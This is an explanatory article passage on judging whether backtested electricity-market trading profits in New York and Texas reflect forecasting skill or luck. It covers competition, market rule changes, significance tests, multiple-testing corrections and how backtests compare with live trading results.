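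Hubert and colleagues also tried 36 pairs of spread thresholds on the test years. The worst pair still earned $3.06 million, which suggests that the profit does not depend on one exact setting. The best was the pair they had used, +$5 and −$30. They say they chose it from the 2020 and 2021 data, so its top ranking may be luck, but the same pattern would appear if they had seen the test results before choosing.

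### What happens when other traders find the same edge

Even a profit that was available in the past can disappear as more traders pursue it. If n traders discover the Long Island opportunity, and each buys the most profitable quantity given what the others buy, the gain on each MWh is $38.12 ÷ (n + 1).

| Traders | Gain left per MWh | Profit per trader | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19.06 | $4,294 | $4,294 |
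| 2 | $12.71 | $1,908 | $3,817 |
| 5 | $6.35 | $477 | $2,386 |
| 10 | $3.47 | $142 | $1,420 |

These profits are before trading costs. The forecast is equally accurate in every row, but a second trader reduces the first one's profit by more than half, and with ten traders each earns about 3% of what a single trader would.

Evidence from actual markets also points to smaller spreads and profits. Capponi and colleagues describe a study in which Jha and Wolak compared California's market before and after it introduced virtual trading in 2011 and found that the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices had narrowed. They also cite Li and colleagues, who found that virtual trading in California had become less profitable since it began.

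Capponi and colleagues' own estimates are harder to interpret. They report that the average price gap decreased by 313% in California and 240% in New York after virtual trading began, but a 100% decrease would already close the gap. If the real-time price had been $1 above the day-ahead price, a 313% decrease would put it $2.13 below, which is a wider gap in the other direction. Averaging percentage changes across hours, some of which started with very small gaps, could also produce such figures. It is therefore hard to tell from them how much profit was left for a new trader.

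The New York backtest shows that large gains were still possible long after virtual trading began. Most came when the grid was under severe stress, and Hubert and colleagues suggest that they may be compensation for taking a risk that other traders avoid. If so, competition might not remove them completely. A strategy that profits from small, regular spreads has less protection from competition.

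### When the market's rules change

A rule change can suddenly make past prices a poor guide to future ones. In March 2025, western Denmark changed how it activates reserve power, so Heiser and colleagues had less than a year of prices from the new system for training and testing.

In October 2025, Europe's main day-ahead auction moved from hourly to quarter-hourly prices. This affects the kind of trade that Narajewski and Ziel studied. Suppose a solar farm expects to produce at 10, 20, 30 and 40 MW in the four quarters of an hour. Before the change, it could sell a constant 25 MW day-ahead, then use the intraday auction to buy back 15 and 5 MW for the first two quarters and sell an extra 5 and 15 MW for the last two. Now it can sell each quarter's expected output in the day-ahead auction. Traders have less need for these corrections, so a model trained on past price differences between the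 two auctions may no longer work.

The change also affects battery backtests based on hourly prices, such as the German tests that end in 2024. A one-hour battery can now charge in the four cheapest quarters of the day, even if they fall in different hours. Quarter-hourly prices may offer larger differences to trade, but the forecaster must predict 96 prices a day instead of 24.

New rules for Texas's real-time market took effect on 5 December 2025, according to ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2026). The operator now chooses energy and reserves together in real time, so it can move a plant's capacity between the two as conditions change. This could prevent some of the price spikes that occurred when capacity was assigned to the wrong one.

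The redesign also lowered the real-time offer cap from $5,000 to $2,000 per MWh and left the day-ahead cap at $5,000, according to Yes Energy, a company that sells power market data. Real-time prices can still go above $2,000, because the cap applies to offers rather than to the final price. Traders without power plants can now make virtual offers for reserves, which gives them another way to profit from differences between the two markets.

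The Texas backtest ended in October 2024, more than a year before these changes. Its most profitable model trained on the previous 90 days of data and updated every week, so in January 2026 a trader would still have been training it partly on prices from the old market. By December 2026, there was one year of prices from the new market. Lago and colleagues recommend testing on at least a year of data, so a test would use all of those prices and leave no earlier ones from the same market for training.

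## Is a backtested profit skill or luck?

Even if a trader could have earned a backtested profit, it may have been luck. Profit comes from relatively few trades, a handful of them very large, and researchers usually report the best of several strategies. Statistical tests can allow for both problems, but most need each day's profit and a record of everything the researchers tried.

### Why profit is noisier than forecast error

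A model's MAE includes the hours when it makes no trade, which don't affect its profit. Suppose a researcher tests a spread forecast for 294 days, the length of the Texas backtest, and its absolute errors average $10 with a standard deviation of $15. Over 7,056 hours, the standard error of the MAE is 15 ÷ √7,056, or about 18 cents. This is the typical distance between the measured MAE and the one an endless test would give. Errors on the same day tend to be similar, so the true standard error is larger. But even if the errors were identical within each day, leaving only 294 independent observations, it would be 87 cents, or about 9% of the MAE.

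Suppose a trader places one bet a day for 294 days and earns $8 a bet on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The standard error of that average is 100 ÷ √294, or $5.83, which is almost three quarters of the average profit.

Electricity spreads also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Hubert and colleagues list the range of hourly spreads in the West zone of Texas from 2018 to 2022:

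| Share of hours | Range of spreads |
|---|---|
| Middle 50% | −$2.02 to +$4.96 |
| Middle 98% | −$77.20 to +$40.39 |
| All | −$5,891 to +$7,676 |

The two most extreme of about 44,000 hours would give the spreads a standard deviation of $46 even if every other spread were zero. Selling 1 MWh in the best hour would have earned as much as the most profitable Texas strategy earns in two and a half years at its average rate.

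### The standard error of daily profit

If daily profits are independent, the standard error of their average is

standard error = standard deviation of daily profit ÷ √(number of days).

The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

t = daily Sharpe ratio × √(number of days).

A strategy with no true profit has a t-statistic above 2 only about 2% of the time, so researchers often treat 2 as the minimum for taking a profit seriously. The best Texas strategy made $2,482 in 294 days, or $8.44 a day. Wang and colleagues do not report how much its daily profit varied, so the table uses several assumed values.

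| Standard deviation of daily profit | t-statistic after 294 days | Days needed for a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.9 | 140 |
| $72 | 2.0 | 291 |
| $100 | 1.4 | 561 |
| $150 | 1.0 | 1,263 |

The result falls short of 2 if the standard deviation is above about $72.

One day can settle the matter. When the average is small compared with the daily variation, the t-statistic is roughly

total profit ÷ √(sum of the squared daily profits).

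The sum of squared daily results includes the largest gain or loss, so the t-statistic can't be much higher than the total profit divided by the size of that gain or loss. If one day produces half the profit, t stays at or below about 2, however steady the other days are. A large loss limits t in the same way, and in Texas a single loss of $1,241 would have been enough to do so.

In the New York backtest, one day produced about a third of the profit, which limits the t-statistic to about 3, and the actual value is lower. Hubert and colleagues report an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.85 for a version with different price-impact estimates, and say its risk-adjusted results were almost the same as the main version's. Over four years, that ratio gives a t-statistic of 0.85 × √4 = 1.7. A profit of $5.76 million could therefore still be luck by the usual standard.

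Steadier profits give stronger evidence of skill. Hubert and colleagues also tested simple strategies that sold 1 MWh whenever the model predicted a spread of at least +$5. The tests covered six New York zones from 2022 to 2025, ignoring price impact and fees.

| Zone | Profit from selling | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $38,215 | 3.5 |
| Central | $20,768 | 1.7 |
| New York City | $16,844 | 1.1 |
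| Long Island | $16,703 | 1.6 |
| West | $16,516 | 1.6 |
| North | $12,250 | 2.1 |

All six made money every year, but only two have a t-statistic above 2. (The t-statistics come from the annual Sharpe ratios, multiplied by two because the test lasted about four years.)

These calculations assume that one day's profit doesn't affect the next day's, and that there are enough days for the average to follow a normal distribution. Heatwaves break the first assumption because they last several days, and rare price spikes make the second less reliable. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio when volatile days come in clusters.

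A t-statistic also doesn't give the probability that a strategy works. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strategies are truly profitable, and a test passes half of them and 5% of the rest. It then passes 25 profitable strategies and about 48 unprofitable ones, so roughly two thirds of the "significant" strategies passed by luck. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list this misreading of the t-statistic among five common errors, along with assuming normal returns and ignoring how many strategies the researcher tried.

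### The best of many unskilled strategies

If 35 people each toss a coin ten times, somebody will probably get eight or more heads. Likewise, a researcher who backtests 35 strategies and reports the best will usually have a good result to show, even if none of the strategies can predict anything.

For independent strategies with a true average profit of zero, the best result depends on the number of trials:

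| Strategies tried | Expected t-statistic of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 35 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If 35 strategies with no skill are tested, the best of them is expected to have a t-statistic above the usual threshold of 2. The threshold has to rise to about 3 to keep the chance that any of them passes below 5%.

Strategies that make similar trades provide fewer independent chances of a lucky result, so the best result expected from luck alone is lower. If every pair has the same correlation, the expected best result is the figure in the table multiplied by √(1 − correlation). For 35 strategies, that gives 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.9 at 0.8.

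Bailey, Borwein and colleagues say a researcher with five years of daily stock market data should try no more than 45 variations of a strategy. The best of 45 unskilled strategies has an expected t-statistic of about 2.2, which over five years corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.2 ÷ √5, or about 1. Many investors would find that attractive. By the same standard, a researcher should try no more than three variations in a 294-day test.

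### Was the Texas profit luck?

Wang and colleagues tested seven models with five strategies that a trader could actually use, which makes 35 pairs. (The other two strategies used perfect foresight.)

| Strategy | Trades | Models that made money | Average profit | Best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | All hours | 5 of 7 | $288 | $1,246 |
| T2 | All hours, if the model is more than 50% sure | 5 of 7 | $308 | $1,070 |
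| T3 | Hour 19 only | 5 of 7 | $1,006 | $2,482 |
| T4 | Hour 19, selling when the predicted spread is above $12 | 7 of 7 | $1,066 | $2,258 |
| T5 | As T4, if the model is more than 50% sure | 3 of 7 | $85 | $1,369 |

Hour 19 was chosen after the test-period results were seen, because at least half of the predictions of a spread above $12 were correct in that hour. The evidence for this came from model G's predictions, and model G then earned the most in that hour.

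Choosing the hour this way adds hidden trials. If the researchers had tried T3, T4 and T5 in each of the 24 hours, they would have had 518 pairs instead of 35, and the best of 518 independent unskilled strategies has an expected t-statistic of about 3. This comparison overstates the problem, because they picked the hour by precision rather than profit, and the strategies overlap heavily. A trader could also have had a good reason to pick an early-evening hour in advance, since solar output is falling while demand is still high.

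The profit from perfect foresight allows a rough estimate of the missing standard deviation. Perfect foresight earned $14,957 in hour 19, or about $51 a day after the $5 trading cost, so the average size of the spread was between $51 and $56. If the spreads were normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation would be $64 to $70. Heavy tails would make it larger, probably well above $72. Model G's daily profit could have varied less if the model didn't trade on many days, but the standard deviation of that profit would have to be below about $49 to reach the stricter threshold of 3.

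There is some evidence of skill, since 25 of the 35 pairs made money after costs. If each pair were an independent coin toss, the chance of 25 or more successes would be 0.8%. The $5 cost makes the result more impressive, because a trader who bought or sold at random every day would expect to lose $1,470 over the test. However, the pairs were far from independent. They used similar models on the same days, so one good month could have made many of them profitable.

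T4 may have made money with all seven models simply because it only sells, and selling in hour 19 paid well in 2024. Hubert and colleagues found that Texas day-ahead prices tended to be higher than real-time prices in their 2024–2025 test, and that their Texas profits came mainly from selling. Wang and colleagues do not report what a trader would have earned by selling in hour 19 every day, so it's impossible to tell how much the forecasts added.

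T5 should help separate skill from luck, because it keeps only the T4 trades where the model was more than 50% sure. Across the seven models, T4 earned $7,465 and T5 earned $593, so about 92% of the profit came from trades where the model was 50% sure or less. Four of the seven models lost money under T5.

Part of this may be explained by one day, 20 August 2024, when all of model G's strategies lost heavily because it had wrongly predicted that the real-time price would be below the day-ahead price. T5 was among them, so the model must have been more than 50% sure. A single large loss has a big effect on a strategy that trades rarely, but it doesn't prove that the model's confidence was useless on other days.

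Model G's lead over the other models looks especially fragile. It earned $905 more under T3 than under T4 by also buying and selling on predicted spreads of $5 to $12, but across all seven models those extra trades lost a combined $420. Model A differed from G only in restarting its training from scratch each week instead of continuing from the previous week's version, yet under T1 A earned $1,246 and G lost $235. A trader who chose hour 19 without knowing which model would win should expect something closer to T3's average of $1,006, or $3.42 a day, and even that depends on choosing the right hour.

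### An untouched test period

The simplest remedy is to choose the model, hour and thresholds on one set of data, then test that single choice on another. This removes the selection bias as long as the researcher uses the second set only once. If the researcher changes the strategy after a disappointing result and tests it on the second set again, that set becomes part of the selection.

The Texas strategy could still be tested this way. About 410 days passed between the end of the backtest and the market redesign in December 2025. Running model G's hour-19 strategy unchanged on those days would give a cleaner estimate than reanalyzing the original 294 days.

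Hubert and colleagues used different years to choose trades and to test those choices. In one version of the New York strategy, they divided the 2020–2021 trades by zone, season, time of day and direction. They kept only groups with at least 50 trades and a t-statistic above 2, then traded those groups from 2022 to 2025. Total profit was slightly lower than from trading all the groups.

Of the 132 possible groups, only 17 had at least 50 trades. By luck alone, we would expect fewer than one of those to have a t-statistic above 2, but at least six did. That suggests a real pattern, although the t-statistics are too high because Hubert and colleagues had already chosen the probability thresholds to maximise profit in the same two years. The later test period makes the result more convincing.

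Testing on a held-out period still requires assuming that the market will keep behaving as it did then. The sample is also small if the period contains only one heatwave.

### A benchmark that needs no forecast

A naive trading benchmark is a rule that anyone could follow without a model, such as always selling or repeating yesterday's winning trade. Beating such a rule is a better sign of forecasting skill than making a profit, because a strategy can profit from a market's average spread without predicting anything else.

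The New York data show how much the benchmark matters. Hubert and colleagues report the average spread in each zone and year, which is enough to estimate the profit from buying 1 MWh in every hour of the test.

| | New York City | Long Island |
|---|---|---|
| Buying only when the model predicts a spike | $40,673 | $52,988 |
| Buying in every hour | $44,000 to $57,000 | $31,000 to $41,000 |

The ranges allow for uncertainty about how much of 2025 the averages cover, and all figures are before fees and price impact. The forecasts earned more than the naive rule on Long Island but less in New York City.

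The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which bought in only about 260 hours in New York City, while the naive trader bought in more than 30,000. At a cost of $5 per MWh, the naive trader would have lost more than $100,000. A benchmark should therefore include the same costs as the strategy and preferably trade a similar amount. For the Texas strategy, a suitable benchmark would be selling 1 MWh in hour 19 every day.

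Even a good Sharpe ratio may need little forecasting skill, as Hirsch and Ziel found with climatology, their simplest model.

### Comparing two strategies day by day

The Diebold–Mariano test can check whether a strategy beat its benchmark by more than chance would produce. It subtracts the benchmark's profit from the strategy's for each day, then calculates a t-statistic for the average difference. The test was designed for forecast errors, but it works the same way for profits.

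Subtracting one strategy's daily profit from the other's removes the luck they share. Suppose two strategies' daily profits each have a standard deviation of $100, and one strategy earns an average of $5 a day more over 294 days.

| Correlation between daily profits | Standard deviation of the difference | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $141 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | $45 | 1.9 |

The test assumes that the average difference is stable over time and that the researcher chose the two strategies before seeing the results. It needs an adjustment if differences on nearby days are correlated. Hirsch and Ziel apply the test to how well their models predicted the battery's bad outcomes, and find fewer significant differences when the owner is less cautious.

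A block bootstrap makes weaker assumptions about how profits are distributed. It builds thousands of artificial histories by randomly drawing blocks of consecutive days from the actual history, with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the total profits from these histories form a confidence interval. Keeping consecutive days together preserves short-lived patterns such as heatwaves.

The bootstrap can only reuse days that happened, so it can't show the effect of a worse spike than any in the data. It can show how much a profit depends on one day. Because days are drawn at random, about 37% of the artificial histories for the New York strategy would leave out its best day, while about a quarter would include it at least twice.

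### Allowing for the strategies that lost

White's Reality Check, named after the econometrician Halbert White, extends the bootstrap to a whole set of strategies. It has four steps:

1. Calculate each strategy's average daily lead over a benchmark.
2. Subtract that average from the strategy's daily results, so that no strategy has a true lead.
3. Draw the same random blocks of days for all strategies and record the best lead. Repeat this thousands of times.
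4. Compare the actual winner with these lucky winners.

If only 3% of the lucky winners matched the actual result, that result would be hard to explain by luck. Drawing the same days for every strategy preserves the correlations between strategies, so the test doesn't require guessing how many of the 35 Texas pairs were independent.

The check needs daily profits for every strategy the researcher tried, including the discarded ones. It can also miss real skill if the set includes many very poor strategies, because step 2 gives them the same chance of a lucky win as the others. Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each strategy's lead by that lead's variability and limiting the influence of strategies that are clearly worse than the benchmark.

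The deflated Sharpe ratio needs less data. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of trials and for profits that are not normally distributed. The formula is

confidence = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − g × S + (k − 1) × S² ÷ 4)].

- S is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio and n is the number of days.
- S₀ is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best unskilled strategy. It equals the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, multiplied by the expected best result for that number of trials (2.1 for 35).
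- g is the skewness of daily profits, which is negative if large losses are more extreme than large gains.
- k is the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution.
- Φ converts the result into a probability from the normal distribution.

A researcher would usually want a confidence of at least 95%.

A rough calculation for the Texas results assumes that all 35 pairs had the same daily standard deviation. Their total profits have a standard deviation of $859, so the best of 35 unskilled pairs would be expected to earn about $1,810 (2.1 × 859). Model G earned $672 more than that. If daily profits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100, the confidence that Model G's profit reflects skill is about 65%. With a standard deviation of $50, it is 78%, still well below 95%.

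Skewness and heavy tails make the Sharpe ratio more uncertain. When one huge loss dominates the record, daily profits can have a skewness of −10 and a kurtosis of 150. With a daily standard deviation of $100, those values would increase the uncertainty by about 45%. Bailey and López de Prado use the same kind of calculation in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* to work out how long a track record needs to be.

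The main difficulty is counting all the trials. A researcher may remember 35 strategies but forget the dozens of informal attempts that led to them. Correlated strategies should also count as fewer trials, but there is no single way to decide how many. Harvey (2013) similarly uses the number of tests to calculate a "haircut" to the reported Sharpe ratio and the minimum profit a strategy needs to be significant.

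### How well backtests predict live results

Evidence from other markets suggests that it is often appropriate to discount backtested profit heavily. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, examined 1,726 rule-based investment strategies that ten financial institutions had marketed to clients. Each had a launch date separating its backtest from its live record. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

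After adjusting all the strategies to the same level of risk, Liu found that the average annual return fell from 4.1% in the last 12 months of the backtest to 1.0% in the first 12 months after launch. Based on a block bootstrap, chance alone was very unlikely to explain the decline. The data leave out trading costs, as well as strategies that the institutions never launched, so investors probably did worse than these figures.

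Most of the apparent skill came from favourable conditions that similar strategies had shared. In their first year, 59% of the strategies earned less than the average of their peers. Returns also fell more for strategies launched after their type had done unusually well. The drop was over four percentage points larger for the fifth whose type had done best before launch than for the fifth whose type had done worst. A virtual bidder who starts selling after a year of high day-ahead prices could face the same problem.

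Liu also cites Falck and colleagues, who found that returns on published trading strategies fell by about 43% after publication, mostly because researchers had fitted the strategies too closely to past data. Neither study covers electricity, so a power trader can't simply take 43% off a backtested profit.

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues followed AI trading methods from backtests to trading with real money. They trained 32 methods on cryptocurrency prices from 2021 to 2023, chose the settings on 2024 prices and tested them on 2025 prices. In the 2025 test, 23 of the 24 machine-learning methods made money, while Bitcoin fell 7.6%.

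They then paper-traded 14 methods from June to September 2026 without changing the settings. Paper trading sends orders to an exchange's simulator as new prices arrive. They also ran an ordinary backtest over the same months, which helps separate two possible causes of failure.

| | 2025 backtest | June–September 2026 backtest | June–September 2026 paper trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of eight machine-learning methods | 36.0% | −17.4% | −9.8% |
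| Best machine-learning method of 2025 | 71.7% | −15.9% | −8.8% |
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

The backtest for 2026 was even worse than paper trading, so delays and poor execution don't explain the collapse. Either the patterns had changed or the methods had been lucky in 2025. Six other methods, including language models and trading agents, all lost money in 2025 but made money in paper trading. Their median return in paper trading was 13.2%, less than half of Bitcoin's gain.

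Yu and colleagues traded four of the methods with real money from 24 August to 21 September 2026. Only one made a profit, of 3.7%, while Bitcoin rose 11.6%. Four weeks is too short to judge any single method, but the results don't support the impressive backtests.

For a virtual bidder, live trading would test the data feed, the bidding deadline and the settlement price as well as the forecast. If the bidder fixes the strategy, the end date and the measure of success in advance, later choices can't bias the result. But live testing takes a long time, and even the live British forecasting contest lasted only three months.

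Suppose the Texas strategy really earns an average of $8.44 a day, with a standard deviation of $100. A trial of 561 days would have only about a 50% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. To raise that chance to 80%, the bidder would have to trade for about 1,130 days, or just over three years, without changing the strategy.
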